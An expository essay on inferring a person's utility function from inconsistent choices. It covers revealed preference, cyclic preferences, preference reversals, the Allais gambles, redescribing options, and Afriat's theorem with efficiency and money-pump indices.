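# Inferring a Utility Function from Inconsistent Behaviour

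## Choices, preferences and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for more preferred options. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy and to judge which policies serve them well, and they usually infer these functions from people's choices. Computer scientists attempt something similar with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from observed behaviour. The method is well understood for a person whose choices are consistent. But psychologists and behavioural economists have found in many experiments that people often choose one way in one setting and the opposite way in another, and what people say they want may match only some of what they do. It is much less clear which utility function such a person has, if any, and whether the person is the best judge of it.

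Mira, an invented person, likes a snack at work. When she orders a week ahead, she picks an apple over a bar of chocolate, but when the day comes and she can have either, she takes the chocolate. When a colleague asks which she prefers, she says the apple. A stale bun is also on offer, but she never takes it when either of the others is available.

Mira's choices, together with the options she had on each occasion, are choice data. What she told her colleague is a stated preference, meaning one that someone reports in words. The timing of the choice is a frame, a feature of the situation that changes what a person chooses but that the observer does not treat as part of the options.

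### Preference relations

A preference relation describes, for each pair of options, whether a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Economists usually start from weak preference. A person weakly prefers x to y if she prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. She strictly prefers x to y if she weakly prefers x to y but not y to x, and she is indifferent if she weakly prefers each to the other.

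Such a relation is a proper ranking if it meets two conditions, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman sets out in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Completeness requires that for any two options x and y, the person weakly prefers x to y, y to x, or both. Transitivity requires that if she weakly prefers x to y and y to z, she also weakly prefers x to z.

Both conditions can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. Sometimes a person lacks a ranking only because she has not thought about the matter, and thinking would settle it in one particular way. In other cases, thinking could settle it in several ways, or could not settle it at all. Hausman sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank two options, though he adds that a person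 who cannot compare them cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons.

Preferences can violate transitivity even when each comparison seems sensible. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher George Schumm, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other balls are equally attractive to her. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue one, so her preferences form a cycle.

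No utility function can represent a cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function u would have to satisfy

u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A).

But if u(A) is greater than u(B), and u(B) is greater than u(C), then u(A) is greater than u(C). The cycle also requires u(C) to be greater than u(A), so no three numbers can satisfy it.

The best-known argument that a rational person avoids cyclic preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then pays to exchange C for B, and then pays to exchange B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for a swap she likes, whatever she has already spent, but a collector who realised what the dealer was doing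 might stop trading.

### What the numbers mean

If a person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a utility function exists for them. Hausman pictures someone writing the options on lined paper, with preferred options higher up and ties on the same row. Every option has a row because the preferences are complete, and none needs more than one because they are transitive. Any numbering of the rows that gives higher rows higher numbers is then a utility function.

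Giving each option a number equal to how many options it is at least as good as, including itself, always works. For the choices Mira makes a week ahead, this gives the apple 3, the chocolate 2 and the bun 1, and for the choices she makes on the day, it gives the chocolate 3, the apple 2 and the bun 1. Each numbering is a valid utility function for its own setting, but no single function fits both, because the apple's number would have to be both higher and lower than the chocolate's.

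With a continuum of options, even a tidy ranking can lack a utility function. Suppose Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. If both qualities vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers reproduces her ranking. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Choice, Preference, and Utility* state this result along with the usual repair, which is to require continuity: if x is at least as good as y at every step of a converging sequence of pairs, it must still be at least as good at the limit. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that a complete and transitive ranking can lack a utility function even when the options are finite in number. The counting rule above shows that it cannot.)

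Only the order of these numbers matters. The numbers 100, 2 and −7 would represent Mira's week-ahead choices as well as 3, 2 and 1, so we can't conclude that she likes the apple fifty times as much as the chocolate. Economists call such a utility function ordinal. Utility in this sense is not a quantity of pleasure, or something that people try to get more of. Many earlier economists thought of it as pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that social scientists should use only the order, because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. In the modern usage, the apple has the higher number because Mira prefers it, so its higher utility can't explain her preference.

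Choices between gambles put more into the numbers. Suppose that Mira, ordering a week ahead, can have either the chocolate for certain or a gamble that gives her the apple with probability p and the stale bun otherwise. When p is close to 1 she takes the gamble, and when p is close to 0 she takes the chocolate. Say that she is indifferent at p = 0.8. Set u(bun) = 0 and u(apple) = 1, and let the utility of a gamble be the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Then

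u(chocolate) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

Frank Ramsey pioneered the derivation of utilities from preferences between gambles in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944. The main condition their theorem adds to completeness and transitivity is independence, which means that if someone prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third gamble. If her preferences meet these conditions and a continuity condition, there is a utility function whose probability-weighted averages rank all gambles as she does.

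The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we give the bun 10 and the apple 50, the chocolate gets 42, and the predicted choices are exactly the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers are thus fixed up to scale and zero point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences stay the same, so on both scales the step from bun to chocolate is four times the step from chocolate to apple. This ratio reflects the risks Mira will accept to get one snack and avoid another. It still doesn't measure how much she enjoys them.

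### From choices to preferences

So far we have started with preferences and assigned numbers to them, but an observer usually has only the choices. The economist Paul Samuelson (1938), in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, wanted to build the theory of demand without treating utility as a psychological quantity. He thought economists had already discredited that idea, and that without it, explanations of behaviour in terms of utility were circular. Samuelson (1948) described the alternative ten years later in *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference*. An observer compares what different batches of goods cost at different prices. If a shopper buys one batch when she could have afforded another, she has revealed a preference for the batch she bought. He wrote that her purchases reveal her whole pattern of preference in this way, "if there is such a consistent pattern".

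Revealed preference does not depend on prices. An option x is revealed to be at least as good as y if the person chooses x from some set of options that also contains y. The usual test of consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that if she ever chooses x when y is available, then whenever she chooses y from a set containing both, she is also willing to choose x from it.

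Suppose an observer knows which options a person would be willing to take from every set, and her choices obey the axiom. Then the revealed ranking is complete, since she takes something from every pair. It is also transitive. Suppose x is revealed at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, and she is offered all three. She would take at least one of them. If she would take z, then by the axiom she would also take y, and if she would take y, she would also take x. So x is always among the options she would take, which means it is revealed at least as good as z. The observer can then number the options by rank to get a utility function.

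Mira breaks the axiom if the apple and the chocolate count as the same options a week ahead and on the day. She has chosen each when she could have had the other, so under the revealed ranking each is at least as good as the other and she must be indifferent. This is hard to believe if she repeats the pattern every week, because an indifferent person has no reason to choose so regularly.

Samuelson's inference assumes that people choose what they prefer. In Hausman's more careful statement, people choose an option at the top of their ranking *among the options they believe to be available*. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison, though eloping with her is still possible. Anyone who ignores what he believed will wrongly infer that he preferred death to eloping. Similarly, an observer learns little about Mira's tastes from her choice of the chocolate if she thought the apple was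 made of wax.

The assumption would be true by definition if "preference" meant whatever choice reveals. Romeo would then prefer death to eloping, in a technical sense of the word. Hausman objects that economists cannot get by with this technical sense. When Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016, shares in private prisons rose sharply, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing such prisons. To explain the rise, an economist has to mention what investors believed and that they preferred higher returns. But investors choose between shares, and nobody offers them a straight choice between higher and lower returns. A defender can reply that preference consists in what people *would* choose if they had the option. This saves the definition but removes its main advantage, since hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than preferences are.

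Hausman seems to have the stronger argument, at least where the aim is to explain what people do. A preference cannot explain a choice if it is just the choice under another name. If the two are distinct, "people choose what they prefer" could be false on a given occasion, and by Mira's own account it is false of her on the day.

### Three senses of "true utility function"

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen complained that his colleagues gave each person a single preference ordering and used it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual behaviour. Sen wrote that someone with no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). The phrase "true utility function" needs similar care because it can mean at least three things.

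In the descriptive sense, a utility function is a compact summary of what someone chooses, and it is true if it reproduces the choices. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that standard economics needs nothing more. Such a summary doesn't assume that the chooser has a mind, so it can fit a plant or an institution as well as a person. No utility function over the three snacks alone is true of Mira in this sense. A function of both the snack and the timing would be true, but less compact.

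In the causal sense, a utility function represents a mental state that combines with the person's beliefs to produce her choices. Hausman thinks economists actually use the word "preference" this way, though philosophers dispute whether preferences are mental states at all. If they are, an observer can ask whether Mira wanted the apple all along and something interfered with her choice on the day, or whether her wants changed during the week. Her answer to her colleague, which a pure summary of behaviour would treat as one more thing she did, may then be a report on her own mind and so evidence about what caused the rest of her behaviour.

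In the welfare sense, a utility function ranks options by how good they are for the person. Economists who evaluate policies often use the ranking that predicts her choices as this welfare ranking too, so they treat giving her an option she ranks higher as helping her. But the two rankings can differ even when she is consistent. Suppose that Mira would enjoy the apple more but takes the chocolate, leaving the apple for a colleague who cannot eat chocolate. All things considered, she prefers to take the chocolate, even though the apple would have been better for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from cases like this, where people act out of concern for others or from moral commitment, that one cannot tie preference closely to both choice and welfare.

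People can also disagree about Mira's welfare even if they agree about every choice she will ever make and everything that goes on in her head when she makes it. Her doctor may think the apple is better for her, while her sister thinks she should have the chocolate and enjoy it.

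## When choices count as inconsistent

Mira's choices break the weak axiom only if the apple she orders a week ahead is the same option as the apple she could have on the day, and only if her tastes stay the same. A man who took sugar in his tea at twenty and refuses it at forty has not contradicted himself, because each choice fits the ranking he had at the time. So anyone who calls a set of choices inconsistent has assumed that the options were the same each time and that the person's preferences did not change.

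People also use the word "inconsistent" for different patterns. Choices may form a cycle. They may depend on how or when an experimenter asks a question, or on how she presents the options. Or they may fit a coherent ranking but break the extra conditions that expected utility theory places on choices between gambles.

### Cycles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles. He began with a rule that many people would find sensible. Suppose an employer cares mainly about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, she picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise, she picks the one with more experience. Three applicants have scores of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. She picks the first over the second and the second over the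 third because of their experience, but she picks the third over the first because their scores differ by 4 points.

Tversky designed five gambles to lead anyone who used a rule like this into inconsistent choices. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before it, and its probability of winning was 1/24 higher, ending with gamble e, which paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Subjects saw the payoffs as figures but the probabilities only as black sectors on a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the higher payoff, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose the better odds.

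Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed this tendency. Over five weekly sessions they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. One subject chose a over b in 15 of the 20 trials, b over c in 17, c over d in 16 and d over e in 17, but chose a over e in only 3. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the subject chose it more than half the time, and by this standard six of the eight had cyclic preferences. Some subjects found it hard to believe they had chosen this way. One subject described the rule he was using almost exactly as Tversky had predicted it. When asked whether it might make his preferences intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

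The repetition matters because a cycle that happens once is easy to explain away. Tversky imagines a man who plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. He agrees to power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, each of which seems cheap next to the price of the car, until he is about to pay $2,593. He may then prefer the simplest car again. His preferences may run in a circle, or he may just have changed his mind about accessories.

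Repeating the choices brings another difficulty, because people can change their minds between trials. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an academic adviser who meets her student three times a week. Each time, the student offers her two of three places to meet. Out of 30 offers of each pair, the adviser picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. By Tversky's standard, her preferences form a cycle. But she always picks the place nearer to where she has just been teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days, so her ranking on any given day is transitive.

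Regenwetter and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of cycles that such shifting could not produce. Let P(x, y) be the share of occasions on which someone chooses x over y. If she has some transitive ranking on every occasion, even if it is not always the same one, then

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

This holds because she must rank x over z whenever she ranks x over y and y over z, and the share of occasions when she does both is at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1. For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, or exactly 1. A second adviser chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but his sum is 1.1, so no mix of transitive rankings can explain his choices.

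When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight subjects, six exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could plausibly explain. The subject described above chose a over c in 70% of trials, c over e in 60% and a over e in 15%, which gives a sum of 1.15. With 20 trials per pair, chance could easily produce that excess. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at updated prices and two new sets of gambles. Only one student exceeded the limits by a statistically significant amount, in two of the three sets.

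Ranyard and Taylor, however, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many people whose majority choices were intransitive, as their model predicted. But the adviser's majority choices are intransitive too, so such choices do not establish that anyone's preferences are intransitive. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several recent attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern failed. The test that Regenwetter and colleagues used is also open to question because it treats every choice as an independent draw from the person's mix of rankings. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasted it with a rival approach. Tversky showed how a sensible rule could lead someone to make cyclic choices, but on balance there is little evidence that people often have cyclic preferences at a single time.

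### Choosing and pricing

There is much stronger evidence that people's answers depend on the kind of question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between bets and then put a price on each one. Every pair contained a safe bet and a long shot. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

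In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Indifference doesn't seem to explain the reversals, because students who reversed had reported preferences as strong as those of students who didn't.

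Those bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested 14 students one at a time with real winnings. After a student named his price for a bet, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to get a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet and received the counteroffer. Otherwise he kept the bet and played it. His price affected whether he sold but not how much he would get, so he had no reason to misstate what the bet was worth to him. Even so, in about 56% of the cases where students had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot.

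The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) made further changes to the method and still found reversals (Collins and James, 2015), though Cox and Grether (1996) later made them less common. Reversals are not limited to students. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found them among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

Taken at face value, the prices imply a cycle. Suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. Then he is apparently indifferent between the long shot and $6, prefers $6 to $4, is indifferent between $4 and the safe bet, and prefers the safe bet to the long shot. But if someone offered him the long shot or $5, he might take the $5. In that case, his choices among bets and sums of money could be transitive, and his prices would fail to match them. In *The causes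 of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded that intransitivity cannot adequately explain the reversals. They mainly attributed them to people overpricing long shots, because people give payoffs more weight when setting a price than when choosing.

### Frames and timing

People can also give different answers to two versions of the same question. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990). Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug as a gift and then decided whether to sell it back for each of the same sums. Students in both groups could leave with either a mug or the money, but the median value they put on the mug was $3.12 when they were choosing and $7.12 when they were selling. The usual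 explanation is that the sellers thought of themselves as losing a mug, and that people notice losses more than gains of the same size.

The experimenters put each student in only one of the groups, so no student gave both answers. But they assigned students at random, so the two groups probably had similar tastes. It is therefore reasonable to infer that many of the sellers would have given lower figures as choosers, though this doesn't show that any particular student was inconsistent.

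When choices vary with timing, it is easy to mistake a difference between the options for a difference in the frame. An office worker who expects to be hungry late in the afternoon has a good reason to want something more filling then than after lunch. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) separated the time of eating from the time of choosing. As Infante and colleagues describe the study, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later, from a menu that included apples and Mars bars. The researchers varied whether people chose after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most of them would be hungrier, and separately varied which of these times the snack would arrive. For snacks arriving at the same time of day, people were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose late in the afternoon, even though their hunger while choosing had no bearing on how hungry they would be a week later.

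Mira's two choices also concern the same snack at the same time, but she makes one a week before eating and the other just before. If she had switched permanently from apples to chocolate, we would probably say that her tastes had changed. Since she switches every Friday and orders apples again on Monday, we could still describe this as a repeated change of taste, much like the adviser's. But the adviser has an obvious reason to change, which is to save herself a walk, and it is less obvious that Mira has one.

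### The Allais gambles

Some choices fit a single ranking of the options and are still inconsistent by the standards of expected utility theory. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a version due to the statistician Leonard Savage, which Infante and colleagues use, people first choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. It helps to picture a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

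| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because it makes them rich for certain. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 because the odds are similar and the prize is five times as large. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both gambles, and if we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical. The independence condition therefore requires people to choose 1 and 3, or 2 and 4.

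We can also see the conflict in the utilities. Let u(500) be the utility of $500,000, and so on. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

u(500) > 0.10 u(2500) + 0.89 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Taking 0.89 u(500) from both sides gives

0.11 u(500) > 0.10 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0).

If she also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10 u(2500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(500) + 0.89 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives the same inequality as before, but the other way round.

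There is no cycle here, since someone could rank the gambles 1, 2, 4, 3 from best to worst, and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 would represent that ranking. But no utility function over sums of money has probability-weighted averages that put the gambles in this order.

### Which choice is wrong

Conflicting choices leave an observer in a similar position to contradictory statements, where at least one must be false but logic alone doesn't show which. As Infante and colleagues point out, we can't tell from the mug experiment whether $7.12 is irrationally high or $3.12 irrationally low. Even if the time of day is a bad reason for picking a different snack, that doesn't make the apple a better choice than the Mars bar. Expected utility theory rules out choosing Gambles 1 and 4 together but doesn't determine which to give up.

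In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) consider someone like Mira, who reverses her choice as the moment of eating gets closer. Some people would trust her earlier choice, because she is less likely to suffer a lapse of self-control at that distance. Others would trust the later one, because she can properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and thinks about it too abstractly beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel comment that her choices alone are not enough to decide between these views.

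Some mistakes are easy to identify. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to pick the cheapest one for the amount they use. Infante and colleagues call this a mistake because we can safely assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing. We can rank the tariffs by price without knowing what any customer thinks of them, but we have no comparable way to rank apples and Mars bars.

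It may also be that neither choice is wrong. Tversky doubted that his subjects were irrational even when their choices were intransitive. A rule that ignores small differences saves effort and gives good results most of the time, and it led to intransitive choices in his experiment because he had designed the gambles to exploit it.

### Redescribing the options

There is a more radical way to deny that anyone has made a mistake, which is to deny that the choices conflict at all. The argument goes like this:

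1. Choices can conflict only if some option was available on more than one occasion.
2. Any two occasions differ in some respect, if only in their date.
3. An observer may include any such difference in the description of the options.
4. So an observer can always describe the options in such a way that none of them is available more than once, and then no choices conflict.

If the day counts as part of each option, Mira never faced the same choice between an apple and chocolate twice. On Monday she preferred "apple chosen on Monday" to "chocolate chosen on Monday", and on Friday she preferred "chocolate chosen on Friday" to "apple chosen on Friday". A utility function that assigns 1 to every option she took and 0 to every option she turned down then fits everything she has ever done. The same method fits a utility function to a rock, by assigning 1 to lying still and 0 to leaping into the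 air.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first two are hard to deny, but the resulting utility function is nearly useless. It is as long as the list of choices it is meant to summarise, and it doesn't predict what Mira will do next Friday, because next Friday's chocolate is a new option. Bernheim and Rangel similarly object that if economists included every feature of a decision in the description of the options, each option would appear in only one decision, and choices would offer little guidance about what is good for the person.

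We could avoid this by allowing only features that recur, but that rule is still too permissive. It allows "chocolate on the day", an option Mira has every week, and a utility function that ranks it above "apple on the day" does predict what she will take. But it also allows features that hide a cycle. The stamp collector pays for one swap after another until she has the stamp she started with. If an observer treats "A in exchange for B" and "A in exchange for C" as different options, her preferences no longer form a cycle, however many times she repeats the swaps. If such distinctions are always allowed, transitivity doesn't rule out any behaviour.

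Some redescriptions, however, seem entirely right. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen imagines a dinner guest who would like an apple from the fruit basket. He takes one if there are two, but politely takes nothing if only one is left. This breaks the weak axiom, because he chooses an apple over nothing in one case and nothing over an apple in the other. But nobody would think him confused. He prefers an apple to nothing, but prefers nothing to *taking the last apple*. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the person's aims or values.

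The new description makes one part of the guest's ranking harder to observe. He can never choose directly between taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another, because the basket cannot contain both exactly one apple and more than one. We can infer that he prefers the second only from the fact that he ranks it above taking nothing and ranks the first below taking nothing.

Regret might rescue the Allais choices in the same way. Someone who picks Gamble 2 and wins nothing has thrown away a certain $500,000. Someone who picks Gamble 4 and wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway. So let "nothing, after turning down a certain $500,000" be a separate outcome with a utility of −2. Let plain nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of 1.2. The expected utilities are then

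- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99
- Gamble 3: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11
- Gamble 4: 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12

and the popular choices are the best ones in both pairs.

Regret explains her choices only if losing on Gamble 4 hurts less than losing on Gamble 2, and that depends on what she finds out. If she chose Gamble 4 and sees that she drew ticket 1, she knows that Gamble 3 would have paid her $500,000. If this feels just as bad as losing on Gamble 2, the expected utility of Gamble 4 drops to 0.10, below that of Gamble 3, and her choices are inconsistent again. So whether regret explains her choices depends on her feelings, which an observer could ask her about. An observer who adds regret only to make her choices consistent could just as well add a thrill of risk-taking to do the same for someone who chose Gambles 2 and 3.

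### Limits on redescription

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to care whether you are taking the last apple from other guests, so the choices of Sen's guest are consistent. It hardly seems rational to prefer an apple because you received it in exchange for one thing and not another, so the stamp collector's cycle still counts as inconsistent. Mira's choices are consistent if it is rational to want a snack more, or less, because of the day on which she picked it, and inconsistent if it isn't.

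Broome's rule seems to give the right answers here, but we need to know which preferences are rational before we can apply it. One person may think it is rational to avoid the unpleasant feeling of regret, so the Allais choices can be consistent. Another may think that a sensible person doesn't reproach herself for losing a bet that was worth taking, so her regret shouldn't count. They will disagree about whether the same choices are consistent, and observing more choices cannot settle it. Broome used this point against philosophers in the tradition of David Hume who hold that preferences need only be consistent with each other. If no preference between two outcomes is irrational in itself, Broome's rule permits every distinction between outcomes, and any choices can again count as consistent.

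Bernheim and Rangel wanted a test that economists could use without first deciding what is rational. They ask what would happen if someone else, such as a government planner, made the decision for the person. A car's colour means the same to its owner whether she or the planner picks the car, so colour belongs to the option. But "chocolate chosen by Mira on Friday" would become "chocolate chosen by the planner on Friday", which Mira has never had the chance to accept or refuse. If such features were part of the options, the planner could learn nothing from her choices. Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat the time of choosing as an "ancillary condition", their term for a frame, and accept that Mira's choices conflict. Her hunger at the time of eating stays in the description of the option, because she will be just as hungry whoever decides.

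The delegation test and Broome's rule can disagree, as they may with Sen's guest. If he minds the other guests going without, it will bother him whoever decides, and both tests let us distinguish the last apple from other apples. But if he only minds *grabbing* it, and would gladly eat it if the host put it on his plate, his reluctance disappears when someone else decides. By the delegation test it is then only a frame, and his choices conflict. Broome's rule would still allow the distinction as long as it is rational to care about one's manners. Similarly, if a planner picks Gamble 2 for a person and it pays nothing, she may be disappointed, but she can't blame herself.

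So the delegation test also involves a value judgement. It leaves out anything that matters to people about making a choice themselves, which might include good manners, responsibility for the result, or the satisfaction of having decided. This makes practical sense, because a planner who decides for people can't give them those things. But a planner could also let them decide, and someone who values her independence may think she has lost something when another person chooses exactly what she would have chosen.

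Even those who accept the test may apply it differently. Few would dispute that seeing an arbitrary number before choosing leaves the options unchanged. The mugs are harder to classify. Bernheim and Rangel treat merely labelling an option the status quo as a frame, but a student who already owns a mug may feel its loss whether she sells it or the experimenter takes it back. If so, the feeling would remain even if someone else chose for her, and it could be part of the option. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line in different places or use another criterion altogether. An economist who thinks the pain of losing a mug makes the student worse off can treat $7.12 and $3.12 as the values of two different things, while one who thinks the pain isn't worth taking into account will say that students gave two values for the same mug.

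## Treating inconsistency as noise

When two of a person's hundred choices conflict, an observer can look at the other 98. If nearly all of them fit a single ranking, it seems reasonable to take that ranking as her preference and treat the few exceptions as errors. Similarly, a surveyor who gets ten slightly different measurements of a wall still assumes that the wall has one length.

To treat inconsistency as noise, the observer needs to know whether any utility function fits all of a person's choices and, if none does, which comes closest. Economists first worked this out for shopping, where prices and budgets show what else a person could have bought.

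### Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shopper makes several trips. On trip i she faces prices pᵢ, a list with one price for each good, and buys a bundle xᵢ, a list of quantities. Write pᵢ·xⱼ for what the bundle from trip j would have cost at the prices of trip i. In these symbols, Samuelson's comparison makes xᵢ directly revealed preferred to xⱼ if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ. Economists drop the word "directly" when a chain of such comparisons leads from xᵢ to xⱼ. The generalised axiom of revealed preference is the condition that

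if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, then pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ.

In words, if xᵢ ranks at least as high as xⱼ in her purchases, directly or through a chain, then she never buys xⱼ on a trip when xᵢ would have cost less. If she did, she could have bought xᵢ, which is at least as good, and spent the change on something else.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed that purchases which pass this test always fit some utility function. In the form that Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives the theorem, the following are equivalent for any finite set of purchases:

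1. The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
2. There are numbers uᵢ and λᵢ, one of each for every trip and every λᵢ above zero, such that uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) for all i and j.
3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function for which every bundle she bought was the best she could afford at the time.

We can read uᵢ as the utility of the bundle from trip i and λᵢ as the value to her of a little more money on that trip. The inequality then limits how much better xⱼ can be than xᵢ, given how much more it would have cost at trip i's prices. From these numbers, we can build the utility function by giving each bundle x the lowest value of uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ) across all trips. A bundle she could have afforded on trip i then gets at most uᵢ, and the bundle she bought gets exactly uᵢ.

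The word "increasing" matters because a person who was indifferent between all bundles could buy anything without contradicting herself. Many utility functions will usually fit the same finite set of purchases.

Now take a shopper who makes two trips and spends 10 on each:

| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Trip 1, prices (1, 2) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Trip 2, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

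On each trip she could have bought the other bundle and spent 2 less. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates the axiom. The inequalities also have no solution. They require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, and since λ₁ and λ₂ are positive, each bundle would need a lower utility than the other.

### How far from consistent

Breaking the axiom by a penny and breaking it by half the budget are both violations, so economists also measure how serious a violation is. Afriat's efficiency index does this by ignoring comparisons that are nearly even. Choose a fraction e between 0 and 1, and count xᵢ as directly revealed preferred to xⱼ only if xⱼ would have cost at most that fraction of what she spent:

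pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ e × pᵢ·xᵢ.

The index is the largest e at which no conflict remains. For our shopper, each comparison requires 8 ≤ 10e. If e is above 0.8, both comparisons are strict and contradict each other. At exactly 0.8 they become ties, which the axiom allows, so her index is 0.8.

To interpret this number, suppose her utility is the quantity of the first good multiplied by the quantity of the second. Both bundles then have a utility of 8. At the prices of trip 1, the cheapest bundle with that utility is (4, 2), which costs 8, so she wasted a fifth of her budget by spending 10. She wasted the same share on trip 2. No other increasing utility function makes her more efficient on both trips, because one of the bundles must be no better than the other, and she paid 10 for it when she could have had the other for 8.

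The money-pump index measures the same failure by how much a trader could profit from it. The trader buys (4, 2) at the prices of trip 1 and (2, 4) at the prices of trip 2, paying 8 each time. He then sells her the bundles she bought on those trips, at the prices she paid, and collects 10 for each. His profit is (10 − 8) + (10 − 8) = 4, and the index is this profit divided by her total spending of 20, or 0.2. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, study the general link between how much money a trader can pump from a consumer and how far she fails to maximise her utility.

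Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, applied the money-pump index to records of households' food purchases. They found many violations, but most were small, and they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational and the records contained some error.

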